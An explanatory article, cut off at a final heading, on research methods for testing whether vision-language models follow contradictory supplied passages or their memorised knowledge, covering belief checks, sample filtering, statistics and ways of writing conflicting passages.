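# Testing whether vision-language models follow supplied passages or memorised knowledge, using synthetic contradictions

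## What a conflicting passage can reveal about a model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can give it a photograph, ask a question about it and get a written answer. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. Papers also call these models multimodal large language models or large multimodal models. They can draw on text supplied with the question or on facts memorised in training. To find out which a model follows, researchers write short passages that contradict the memorised facts and record which answer the model gives.

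### From picture to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, a neural network that has learned from large numbers of pictures, cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing its visual features. A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format in which the language model represents words. The language model takes in the converted vectors together with the question and generates an answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, write the process compactly for an image $X_v$ and a question $X_t$:

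$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad \text{answer} = f([H_v, H_t])$$

Here $g$ is the image encoder, $W$ the projector, $f$ the language model and $H_t$ the vectors for the question's tokens. The square brackets mean that the two sequences are joined end to end.

The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes this layout as standard. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a recent example, in which the projector also compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token. Some developers instead train a model on images and text together from the start, and others give the language model access to the image through separate layers. In the common design, the image vectors enter the language model "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it for Qwen2.5-VL, and form one sequence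 with the question and any accompanying text.

The context is everything in the model's input sequence: the image, the instructions, the question and any passages supplied with it. Memorised knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, is stored in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. It does not change after training ends. A model trained on thousands of sentences about the Eiffel Tower can answer that it is in France without being given a document.

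Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy for a model's outdated knowledge. The system searches a collection of documents, or the web, and adds what it finds to the model's context before the model answers. This does not change the weights, so an outdated fact remains in the model alongside the newer document in its context. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) regard conflicts between the two as inevitable in such systems.

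### Why a correct answer does not show its source

Suppose a vision-language model is given a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, a passage containing the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and the question of which country the tower is in. If the model answers "France", it may have used the passage, or it may have recalled the fact and ignored the passage. Asking more questions of this sort does not help, because a model that never uses the passages could still answer a thousand of them correctly. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, who worked with text-only models, called this an "ambiguous and opaque division of labour" between two sources of knowledge.

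If the passage is changed to "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", the model's memory and the passage lead to different answers. "France" is the memory answer, the one the model gives without a passage, and "Japan" is the passage answer. The example comes from *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026), a study of vision-language models. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) states the condition formally: memorised knowledge supports an answer $a_{\text{int}}$, the external evidence supports $a_{\text{ext}}$, and $a_{\text{int}} \neq a_{\text{ext}}$. The inference requires this inequality because, if a model had memorised that the tower is in Japan, the answer "Japan" would not show which source it used.

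Whether a passage conflicts with memorised knowledge depends on the model, so the same passage can contradict one model and agree with another. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) asked text-only models quiz questions from the TriviaQA collection without any document, then kept the questions where a model's answer disagreed with the real document. They kept 33 per cent of the questions for Llama2-7B and 15 per cent for the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

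Even when the conflict is real, the probe identifies only which source prevailed in a disagreement. The model may rely on a different source when the two agree, because a contradiction is an unusual input that may change how it behaves. Longpre and colleagues found signs of such a change, as their model was more confident on the original passage than on the altered one in 64 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the question set. An answer that follows the passage can also depend on memorised knowledge. The Tokyo passage does not contain the word "Japan", so a model that answers "Japan" has combined the passage with its memorised knowledge of where Tokyo is.

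A conflict probe classifies answers regardless of whether they are true. "France" is factually correct, but it still counts as evidence that the model relied on memory. Whether that reliance is desirable depends on how the model is used.

### What the photograph adds

In the text-only version of the test, the Eiffel Tower is a named subject because the question includes its name: "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" It is a pictured subject when the model is given a photograph of it and asked, "Which country is this building in?" The model must then recognise the tower before it can recall the memorised fact or connect the photograph to a passage about the Eiffel Tower.

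Cohen and colleagues separated recognising a subject from recalling facts about it, in an experiment without conflicting passages. They showed each model 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and kept only the subjects it named correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, correctly named 925 of them. The researchers then asked factual questions about these subjects, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", once with the name and once with a photograph in its place. Accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 45 per cent with the name to 28 per cent with the picture. Qwen2-VL, which was trained differently, lost only about four points. So a model can recognise a subject and know a fact about it, but still fail to give that fact when shown a picture.

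Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found the same weakness more widely, again after discarding the pictures that a model had misidentified. Of 14 models, 11 answered fewer questions correctly from pictures than the text-only comparison did from names. The loss was large for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 19 per cent against 30 for the language model it was built on, and smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 73 per cent with pictures and 77 with names. Two Gemma-3 models showed no loss, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures. This variation among models from 2023 to 2025 is a reason not to treat the loss as a fixed property of all vision-language models.

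Because of the extra step, each possible answer to a conflict probe has more than one explanation. Suppose the model answers "France" to the photograph despite the Tokyo passage. It may have recognised the tower, detected the contradiction and kept to the memorised fact. It may instead have recalled the fact without linking the building in the photograph to the name in the passage, and so failed to apply the passage rather than rejecting it. Or it may have guessed from the Parisian streets in the background. Cohen and colleagues report a similar case, in which a model inferred from a person's French national team uniform that they spoke French.

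The answer "Japan" is also ambiguous. Tokyo is the only place in the context, so a model that did not recognise the tower could still answer from that location. This explanation is weaker when the question names the subject, because the model can match that name directly to the same name in the passage.

Even an answer that is neither "France" nor "Japan" can reflect a failure between the two steps. When Cohen and colleagues asked for the spouse or parent of a pictured person, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture. The model had recognised the person but had not gone on to the second step. In the Eiffel Tower case, the equivalent mistake would be to answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked for a country.

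Checking beforehand that the model can name the subject rules out some of these explanations, but not the one about background clues. Paraselli and colleagues found that models tend to answer from memory more often when the subject is pictured than when it is named, and how to interpret that result depends on which of the steps produced it.

### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues sort the conflicts that a language model can meet into three kinds, by where the two contradictory pieces of information sit.

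In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts knowledge stored in the model's weights. For example, the Tokyo passage contradicts the memorised answer "France". According to the survey, this is the most extensively investigated of the three types of conflict, and it is the one discussed here.

In an inter-context conflict, two parts of the context disagree, as when one retrieved passage places the tower in Tokyo and another places it in Osaka. Research on these conflicts addresses different questions. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), for instance, tests seven text-only models on 5,781 such cases and finds that they consistently prefer whichever evidence comes earlier, an effect that cannot occur with a single passage.

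An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within a model's weights. It shows when the model's answer to a question changes with the wording. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictory training data, and notes that a context-memory conflict is easier to control because an experimenter can change the context at will.

A model that places the tower in France under one wording and in Belgium under another has no consistent memorised answer for a passage to contradict, so its answers in a conflict probe would be hard to interpret. The photograph is also part of the context. If it shows a French flag or a Paris street sign, the Tokyo passage contradicts the picture as well as the model's memory, and the apparent context-memory conflict is partly an inter-context one.

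### The steps of a probe

Studies differ in their details, but a complete conflict probe goes through the following steps.

1. Elicit the belief. The researcher shows the model the photograph and asks for the country with no passage present. The reply, here "France", is the closed-book answer, and it stands as evidence of what the model has memorised.
2. Write the conflicting passage. The researcher composes a text that supports a different answer. Early work took a genuine passage and swapped one name for another; Longpre and colleagues turned the United States' declaration of war on Germany in 1917 into a declaration of war on Taiwan.
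3. Present the passage with the question. Paraselli and colleagues put the passage first, then the subject as either a name or an image, then the question. The passage may be ordinary text or a rendered passage, that is, an image of its text.
4. Classify the answer. Each response counts as the memory answer, the passage answer or something else, and the shares of the three add up to one. Jia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, report for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on multiple-choice questions, a memory rate of 67 per cent, a passage rate of 30 per cent and 3 per cent of other answers.
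5. Compare with control conditions. A memory rate of 67 per cent means little until something else has been held constant around it.

The choice of control depends on the claim. Paraselli and colleagues keep the passage and the question's meaning the same and change only whether the subject appears as a name or a picture, so a difference in the memory rate suggests that the form of the subject caused it. Lee and colleagues keep the wording of the passage and change only whether it appears as text or as an image. To control for the editing itself, Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This edit introduces no contradiction, so if the model now gives a wrong answer, the change to the text probably caused it.

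### Who needs the result

These tests are most obviously useful to people building systems that must work from documents newer than the model. Suppose a museum visitor photographs a painting and asks which country owns it, and the system retrieves a notice that the painting changed hands last month. The notice is right and the model's memory is out of date, so the builder needs the model to follow the notice. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, names such updates as a prevalent cause of conflict between context and memory. The results of Jia and colleagues suggest that retrieval alone may not be enough, since the average memory rate was higher than the passage rate in all four models of their main comparison.

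Lee and colleagues note that software agents receive evidence as web pages, PDFs, screenshots and scanned documents, and a builder would want the same content to influence the agent equally in each form.

Anyone defending a system against planted falsehoods wants the model to keep the memorised fact instead. Xu and colleagues treat misinformation as the second main cause of context-memory conflict. A high passage rate is therefore desirable for the museum but not for a service that retrieves pages strangers can edit. Xu and colleagues criticise proposed remedies for overlooking this difference, since a model trained always to follow its context will repeat a false document as readily as a true one.

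## Establishing what the model already believes

A passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo conflicts with a model's memory only if the model would otherwise place the tower somewhere else. If the photograph instead shows an obscure town hall that the model has memorised nothing about, a passage placing it in Tokyo creates no conflict. The model will probably answer "Japan" because it has no other information, and the researcher will record a passage answer. A test with many such items would produce a high passage rate even though the items rarely conflicted with the model's memory.

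Researchers therefore need evidence of a belief, meaning an answer that the model gives dependably without a passage. A single closed-book answer can mislead, because the model may have guessed or misidentified the subject. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) give an example of misidentification in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. They showed a model a picture of Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, and asked where the palace complex was. The model answered "Beijing" because it mistook the palace for the Forbidden City. Its belief about the Forbidden City's location was correct, and a passage about Mukden Palace would not have contradicted it.

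### Three ways of checking

The simplest method is to treat whatever the model answers without the passage as its memory, as Jia and colleagues do in MMKC-Bench, their set of 1,593 test items. Every model then faces the same items, so models are easy to compare. But the method also counts guesses as memory. Each multiple-choice question has four options: the true answer, two false alternatives and an unrelated distractor. A model that guesses evenly among them will choose the passage's answer a quarter of the time, in which case there is no conflict. Otherwise its guess becomes the "memory answer", and if it guesses differently the next time, the change can look like an effect of the passage.

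Jia and colleagues reduce this risk by using very prominent subjects, which a language model listed for them. But a model can know a famous person without knowing every fact about them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the passage answer to 96 per cent of their multiple-choice questions about dates in people's lives, from which Jia and colleagues concluded that such knowledge is fragile. Paraselli and colleagues tested the same model on an enlarged set of celebrities, and it recalled the birth year in only about a third of the cases where it had named the person. Some of the 96 per cent may therefore involve facts that the model never knew. But the model also gave very few memory answers on the birth years it did recall, so ignorance does not explain the whole result.

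Lee and colleagues guard against guessing by asking the model each question five times and keeping only the questions for which all five answers agree. The questions are text only, so they always name the subject. The options are the answers from the source dataset plus "none of the above". If the model chooses "none of the above" all five times, the researchers ask for a free-form answer and use that instead. A model choosing evenly at random among four options would pass only once in 256 attempts on average.

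Requiring all five samples to agree is much stricter than requiring a majority. If a model gives its most likely answer with probability $p$ each time, that answer passes with probability $p^5$. At $p = 0.6$, it would pass 8 per cent of the time but win a majority 68 per cent of the time. The strictness of the test also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely option, so all five samples agree even when another option is almost as likely.

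Lee and colleagues do not require a model's belief to be true. If a model consistently placed the Eiffel Tower in Belgium, an accurate passage would count as the conflicting one. They criticise earlier multimodal work for not checking what a model believes or for assuming that its memory is always correct.

Paraselli and colleagues require the model to recognise the subject and hold a correct belief about it. They show the model the picture with an instruction such as "Name the building in this image" and compare its reply with the subject's recorded name. If the model names the subject correctly, they ask the factual question twice, once with the name and once with the picture. A second language model, Llama-3-8B, judges whether each answer is correct and treats a refusal as incorrect. They keep an item only if the model passes all three checks. This removes items the model gets wrong, but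 it can also remove items it knows. For example, the model could fail the name comparison by answering "La Gioconda" for the *Mona Lisa*.

Vo and colleagues found replies to open naming questions hard to grade, so they asked yes-or-no questions instead. To pass, the model must answer yes to the true name and no to three others of the same type. A model that always answers yes fails, and one that answers at random passes one time in sixteen. Vo and colleagues also ask the model each factual question with a blank white image and discard the question if the model still answers correctly, because a correct answer is then no evidence of knowledge about the pictured subject. A weakness of the yes-or-no format is that the question supplies the name. A model may answer yes to "the Eiffel Tower" yet fail to produce the name unaided, which it must do to match a photograph to a passage.

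### How many items survive

Paraselli and colleagues began with 37,970 candidate pairs, each made up of a subject and a statement that contradicts a known fact about it. Of these, 1,942 (5 per cent) remained for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1,088 (3 per cent) for Mistral's similarly sized Ministral-3-8B. Using a model about ten times as large, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, raised the number only a little, to 2,600.

| Fact in question | Candidate pairs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: subject named | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: fact also recalled | Ministral-3-8B: subject named | Ministral-3-8B: fact also recalled |
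|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Celebrity: occupation | 952 | 418 | 328 | 268 | 184 |
| Celebrity: birth year | 952 | 418 | 142 | 268 | 34 |
| Celebrity: nationality | 952 | 418 | 308 | 268 | 162 |
| Building: country | 5,410 | 522 | 454 | 194 | 178 |
| Building: completion year | 5,410 | 522 | 90 | 194 | 32 |
| Building: architect | 5,410 | 522 | 24 | 194 | 10 |
| Artwork: artist | 9,442 | 1,020 | 228 | 736 | 216 |
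| Artwork: current country | 9,442 | 1,020 | 368 | 736 | 272 |
| All | 37,970 | 4,860 | 1,942 | 2,858 | 1,088 |

Most pairs were lost because the model did not recognise the subject. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the subject in 13 per cent of the pairs and Ministral-3-8B in 8 per cent. Each model then failed to recall the fact in about 60 per cent of the remaining pairs, though this varied widely between facts. Of the 522 building pairs in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised the subject, it recalled the country in 454, the completion year in 90 and the architect in 24. Whether a model has a belief to contradict therefore depends on the fact as much as on the subject.

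Lee and colleagues' samples also vary widely between models. In ConflictQA, one of their two datasets, they kept 4,049 of the 9,544 items for GPT-4o and 589 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. In the other, NQ-Swap, they kept between 2,169 and 3,310 of the 4,746 items, depending on the model. These counts do not rank the models by knowledge. The researchers kept only 1,198 ConflictQA items for Claude Sonnet 4.5, far fewer than for the older GPT-4o. One possible reason is that they used a version of ConflictQA generated with GPT-4, whose answers may suit a closely related model.

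### What ten items can show

Ministral-3-8B had ten architect pairs left. It gave the memorised answer on three when the building was named and on six when it was pictured. Paraselli and colleagues report this gap as 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 60.

They calculated the interval by bootstrap. In this method a program draws ten pairs at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and works out the gap again. It does this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. Suppose that three pairs changed to the memory answer when the building was pictured and that none changed the other way. A random draw then misses all three with probability

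$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

This is slightly more than the 2.5 per cent that the interval cuts off at the bottom, so the lower end is zero. A draw contains six or more changed pairs 4.7 per cent of the time and seven or more 1.1 per cent of the time, so the upper end is 60. The data are therefore compatible with both no effect of the picture and a very large one.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the ten pairs as independent. The celebrity set contains 476 people and 952 pairs for each fact, or two pairs per person. If the buildings also have two pairs each, as the even numbers throughout the table suggest, the ten pairs come from five buildings.

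Small groups can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ministral-3-8B kept 34 birth-year pairs and gave no memory answers on them in either form, so the reported interval runs from 0 to 0, because bootstrap resampling of all zeros always produces zero. A model with a true memory rate of 8 per cent would have about a one in seventeen chance of giving no memory answers to 34 independent questions. The 216 artist pairs for the same model support a much firmer conclusion, with a gap of 49 points and an interval from 42 to 55.

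### Different items for different models

After filtering, each model is tested on its own set of items. This does little harm when the comparison stays within one model, as when Paraselli and colleagues compare named with pictured subjects, but it makes comparisons between models harder. If one model has a higher memory rate than another, it may have a stronger general tendency to favour memory over the passage, or its remaining items may simply concern facts for which any model would do so.

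Filtering also shifts the sample towards famous subjects. Celebrities make up 8 per cent of the candidate pairs but 40 per cent of those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept. They were already well known, since Paraselli and colleagues chose the additional ones by Wikipedia page views. An experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that, even among popular subjects, a recognition check favours those the model knows most about. They divided the subjects that a LLaVA-MORE model could name by whether it could identify them from its early layers or needed later ones. The model answered factual questions about the early group more accurately, even when the questions used names (44 per cent against 35). Cohen and colleagues infer that a model recognises a subject sooner when it knows more about it. If so, a test restricted to recognised subjects will tend to contain the beliefs that are hardest to dislodge,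 and its memory rate may be too high for less familiar material.

One remedy is to compare models only on items that all of them passed, but the test can then be no larger than the weakest model's set. Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept 136 architect pairs, but a set shared with Ministral-3-8B could contain at most ten. The shared items would also be even more famous, because every model must know them. Vo and colleagues similarly shrink their test by removing a question for all four of their models if any one of them can answer it from a blank image. Venhoff and colleagues instead keep testing each model until it has answered 1,000 questions about subjects it identified correctly, which equalises the number of questions, though the questions themselves can differ between models.

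Another remedy is to report each type of fact separately, as Paraselli and colleagues do. An overall average would mix occupations, which models often know, with architects, which they rarely know, and the mixture would differ from model to model. They add that the share of surviving items indicates how well a model knows that type of fact. However, separate reporting produces small groups and many comparisons. Seven models and eight types of fact give 56 intervals, and even if pictures had no effect at all, about three of them should exclude zero by chance.

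### When the name and the picture bring out different beliefs

Even a single model's belief about a single fact may depend on whether the question shows the subject in an image or names it in text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Cross-Modality Knowledge Conflicts in Large Vision-Language Models*, attribute this partly to how developers assemble the models. The image encoder and the language model usually learn from different data, so what the encoder has learned about a building may differ from what the language model has learned about it from text.

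To measure the disagreement, Zhu and colleagues put the same multiple-choice question to a model twice, once with a picture and once with a sentence naming the subject. They counted only subjects that the model could identify. On ViQuAE, a set of questions about named entities, LLaVA-7B changed its answer in 42 per cent of cases and the larger LLaVA-34B in 25 per cent. Some of these changes occur because a model finds it harder to use a picture at all. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtracted the difference in accuracy between the two forms from the rate of changed answers:

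$$\text{conflict rate} \geq \text{flip rate} - (\text{accuracy by name} - \text{accuracy by picture})$$

This gave at least 21 per cent for both models, after rounding, and they concluded that greater size does not remove the conflict.

However, the formula also counts answers that don't reflect conflicting beliefs. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly only when the subject is named, $b$ the share it answers correctly only when the subject is pictured, and $c$ the share on which it gives two different wrong answers. The flip rate is $a + b + c$ and the difference in accuracy is $a - b$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the supposed minimum, $2b + c$. Two unrelated guesses can fall into $b$ or $c$ as easily as two firm beliefs can. Without repeated samples of each answer, 21 per cent is better read as a rate of inconsistency in models of that time than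 as a minimum rate of contradictory beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues found a different problem, a recall gap that also affects larger models. LLaVA-1.6-34B answered 66 per cent of questions correctly when the subject was named and 53 per cent when it was pictured. They explain this by proposing that the model uses much of its processing for recognition and has little left for recall. Results from Venhoff and colleagues fit this account, at least for some models. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B could reason in writing before answering, its accuracy with pictures rose from 28 to 43 per cent, so many of the facts were already in its weights. Its text-only counterpart rose from 30 to 35 per cent, and LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve. A closed-book answer can therefore depend on how much the model may write first, and a belief established in one format may not carry over to a probe that uses another.

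A name can also be a weaker cue than a picture. Many artworks share a title, and Paraselli and colleagues found that models recalled facts about artworks less well from the title than from the picture until the researchers added the year of completion.

These differences matter most for a probe that compares named and pictured subjects. If the model answers "France" to the name and "Italy" to the photograph, the Tokyo passage contradicts a different belief in each condition. Paraselli and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the correct answer in both forms. This also excludes the many facts that a model can recall in only one form, so their results apply to facts it can recall in both. Each check is pass or fail, so a belief still qualifies if it is strong when the subject is named but only just strong enough to pass when the subject is pictured.

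### Stability and strength

Repeated sampling does not solve this last problem, because a model can give the same answer every time without holding it firmly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on text-only models in *Illusions of Confidence?*. They selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples, a far stricter standard than five out of five. When the model then read replies from several other agents who agreed on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100 to 34 per cent. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents named him.

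Agreement between samples therefore measures stability under unchanged conditions. It does not show how much contrary evidence the model would withstand. The fall in accuracy is not a clean measure of weak belief either, because a model may defer to a group about a fact that it knows well. But if deference were the whole explanation, all equally stable facts should be about equally vulnerable, and they were not. What distinguished them was how well the model knew related facts. For the Eiffel Tower, these might include its designer, its year of completion and the river beside it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues combine the target fact and its $m$ neighbours in one score:

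$$S = \hat{p}_{\text{target}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Each $\hat{p}$ is the share of samples in which the model answers that question correctly. The exponent turns the product into a geometric mean, so having more neighbours does not in itself lower a fact's score. The researchers took the facts that the model had answered with perfect consistency, ranked them by this score, and applied a milder form of the group pressure. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 82 per cent on the top 35 per cent of facts and to 71 per cent on the bottom 35 per cent. The other three models were also more accurate on the top group than on the bottom group.

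Another advantage of the score for conflict probes is that it requires no contradictory text. If researchers kept only beliefs that resisted contradiction, that selection would itself produce the high memory rate that the probe is supposed to measure. But the score requires many more responses. Xu, Zhao and colleagues used 30 samples for each target and 10 for each of about eight neighbours, or more than 100 responses per fact, while Lee and colleagues need five. For a pictured subject, researchers would also have to ask the neighbouring questions with the photograph, since good recall by name does not guarantee good recall by picture.

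## Writing a passage that contradicts the model

Once a researcher knows that a model places the Eiffel Tower in France, they can write a passage that places it somewhere else. How they write the passage can determine whether the model follows it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested text-only models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 with two kinds of passage that contradicted their memorised answers. The models tended to keep their memorised answers when the researchers had swapped one name for another in an existing text, but readily followed passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch. Earlier researchers had used swapped names and concluded that language models stick to what they have memorised. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to their more coherent and convincing passages.

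### Swapping a name in a real passage

Entity substitution, the method behind that earlier conclusion, starts from a real document. Longpre and colleagues took a question $q$, its answer $a$ and a passage $c$ containing the answer, and converted them as follows:

$$(q, a, c) \rightarrow (q, a', c')$$

Here $a'$ is the substitute answer, and $c'$ is the passage with every $a$ replaced by $a'$. A program labelled each answer as a person, date, number, organisation or location and discarded questions whose answers fit none of these types. In the basic version, it then drew a substitute of the same type from the answers to other questions in the dataset. NQ-Swap is a set of such passages made from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages that answer them.

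Suppose that a real passage describes the Eiffel Tower and the question asks for its country. The answer is "France", so the program replaces only that word:

> The Eiffel Tower is a wrought-iron lattice tower on the Champ de Mars in Paris, Japan. French engineer Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair.

The passage now puts Paris in Japan but still contains "French", because the swap replaced only the word "France". If the question had asked for the city, the swap would have put the tower in "Tokyo, France". Xie and colleagues report a real swap with the same fault, which produced "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." It may have relied on memorised knowledge, but the monument and the country in the passage also pointed to that answer.

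Human readers also have some trouble with the swaps. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind of edit by hand. They found the substitute grammatical in 84 per cent of passages with a basic same-type swap, and the original answer grammatical in 98 per cent of unaltered passages. When they marked the words that answered the question, they chose the substitute in 82 per cent of these altered passages and the original answer in 91 per cent of the unaltered ones. So some of a model's failures to return the substitute come from passages where a person would not find it either.

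Entity substitution remains attractive because it takes little effort and leaves the rest of the text authentic, so a difference between a model's answers to the original and altered passages must come from the swapped name or from how badly it fits.

### Filling in a template

Paraselli and colleagues avoid leftover prose by using almost none. They take three facts about each subject from Wikidata, a public database, and put them into fixed sentences. They then replace one of the facts. With the country changed, the passage about the Eiffel Tower would be:

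> The Eiffel Tower was designed by Stephen Sauvestre. The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. The Eiffel Tower is located in Japan.

For buildings, the researchers drew the false country from a pool of 20 countries, the false architect from a pool of 20 renowned architects, and the false completion year from within 20 years of the true one. For artworks, they used pools of 20 artists and 20 countries. The building template names the country itself, such as "Japan", so the model doesn't need to infer it from a city such as Tokyo.

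Identical sentences make it easy to compare thousands of subjects, and the only clues left to the true country are the other two facts. But the wrong answers come from small pools, so they recur often. If the draws were even, the 5,410 building pairs for each type of fact would use each of the 20 countries about 270 times. A model that is unusually likely or unlikely to answer "Japan" would therefore affect the results for hundreds of items. The template also places a famous tower in Japan without any explanation or supporting detail.

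### Having a language model write the passage

Xie and colleagues used generated passages instead of real documents. They asked each model a question without a passage and had it write out the background to its answer. They then chose a substitute answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. For example, when the model's memorised capital of the Kingdom of France was Paris, the substitute was Néma, a town in Mauritania. Most questions in the resulting dataset, ConflictQA, come from PopQA, which covers 14,000 facts about people, places and works. The rest are true-or-false questions, for which the researchers reversed the model's answer.

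A passage of this kind about the Eiffel Tower might be:

> The Eiffel Tower is one of Tokyo's best-known landmarks. The city's official tourism website lists it among the sights of the Minato district, and visitors from all over Japan climb it for the view of Tokyo Bay.

The researchers then applied two checks. First, a separate language model judged whether each passage supported its answer, and they kept only the items that passed. They inspected 200 of these judgements by hand and found 99 per cent of them correct. Second, they tested each model's belief by giving it the background it had written itself and repeating the question. On PopQA, Llama2-70B changed 2 per cent of its answers and Vicuna-33B changed 17 per cent, even though the background supported their original answers. The researchers discarded these items as weak beliefs. After both checks, 9,544 PopQA items remained for GPT-4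 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B.

The passages read more naturally than swapped ones, but they also contain arguments. ChatGPT's text about Néma cites an official government website and mentions a royal palace in the town, and neither would appear after a simple swap. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't show whether the models responded to the text's coherence, the invented evidence in it, or both.

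### Pairing an image with an altered description

Researchers can attach the false information to a picture. In MMKC-Bench, Jia and colleagues store each fact as an image and its description. The conflicting version pairs an altered description with a different, unedited picture of the same subject.

They alter the descriptions in three ways. An entity recognition conflict gives the subject a false name, and the question asks what the picture shows. One example calls the Sydney Opera House the Eiffel Tower and adds that "The Eiffel Tower is an Australian landmark building". An entity knowledge conflict keeps the right name but changes a fact, such as moving Elon Musk's year of birth from 1971 to 1974. A visual semantic conflict changes the meaning of a gesture, action, facial expression or symbol, as when an "OK" sign becomes a gesture of rejection.

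The question about the Eiffel Tower's country would be an entity knowledge conflict, although MMKC-Bench limits these to people and brands. The model would receive a second photograph of the tower with this text:

> The building in this image is the Eiffel Tower. The Eiffel Tower is located in Japan.

The benchmark has 757 items of the first kind, 669 of the second and 147 of the third. These add up to 1,573, the total in the preprint, but the total in the text of the published version is 1,593.

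A language model wrote the altered descriptions from prompts that Jia and colleagues reproduce. The prompts require it to change one item and keep all other information the same. In the worked example for false names, a description of the White House becomes one of the Forbidden City, but the building is still neoclassical and still in the United States. Someone who knows the Forbidden City has reason to distrust the text both for misnaming the picture and for getting the Forbidden City wrong. Another worked example changes Musk's nationality and produces the ungrammatical phrase "an Chinese".

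People checked the benchmark at several stages, reviewing every image, removing unsuitable items, rewriting ambiguous questions and correcting wrong answers. These checks can catch a wrong picture or a broken question, but they might not catch a claim that the Forbidden City is in the United States, because the prompt gives that claim as an example of a good answer.

### Changing one step and rewriting the rest

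Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, criticise simple swaps for leaving mismatched details in the passage. For example, changing "lion" to "tiger" in a passage about lions leaves the tiger living in a pride. Their dataset, REAL-VQA, uses a more elaborate procedure that begins with the reasoning a question requires.

To work out which country a photograph shows, a model might recognise the Eiffel Tower, place it in Paris and place Paris in France. Ye and colleagues write such a chain as $e_1 \xrightarrow{p_1} e_2 \xrightarrow{p_2} y$, where $e_1$ is the pictured subject, $e_2$ an intermediate entity, $y$ the answer, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the relations between them. Each of the five parts is a "reasoning-pivot" if someone with no prior knowledge could not reach the answer without it. A pivot is in conflict when the available information contains two assertions about it that cannot both be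 true. The claim that the tower is in Tokyo creates such a conflict because the city is a step on the way to the country, but a false completion year does not, since the year isn't needed to work out the country.

The researchers then rewrite the passage around the changed pivot. Their own example begins with the Eiffel Tower and replaces it with the Statue of Liberty, which belongs to the same category in Wikidata. They retrieve the real Wikipedia article on the statue and give it to GPT-4o along with three demonstrations. GPT-4o must rewrite the paragraph about the tower so that it describes the statue, keep the original length and tone, and take its facts only from the article. The result might be:

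> The Statue of Liberty is a copper statue on Liberty Island in New York Harbor. France gave it to the United States, and it was dedicated in 1886.

Everything in this passage is true, so it conflicts with the photograph only if the model takes it as a description of the photograph. A model that recognises the Eiffel Tower can treat the passage as irrelevant without rejecting any of its claims. For a conflict probe, a researcher would have to write a passage that names the Eiffel Tower but describes its surroundings as Tokyo.

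REAL-VQA also differs from a conflict probe in the passages it supplies. Each item has five passages of about 50 words, at least one of which supports the correct answer. In one published item, the picture shows people who travelled on a ship, and the question is where that ship was built. Two passages give the correct answer, Glovertown in Newfoundland, and the other three each name a different town. The conflict is mainly between the passages themselves (inter-context conflict), and the researchers do not establish how a model would answer without them. They aimed to train models to detect disagreement between retrieved texts.

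GPT-4o scored every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers kept items whose scores totalled at least 80, with none below 6, and experts then verified them. This left 4,149 items for training and 629 for testing. The scoring instructions cover the image's relevance, the question's wording, whether the conflicts are real, and whether the style is fluent and encyclopaedic. GPT-4o also wrote the passages, so it may have scored their style leniently.

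### Choosing the false answer

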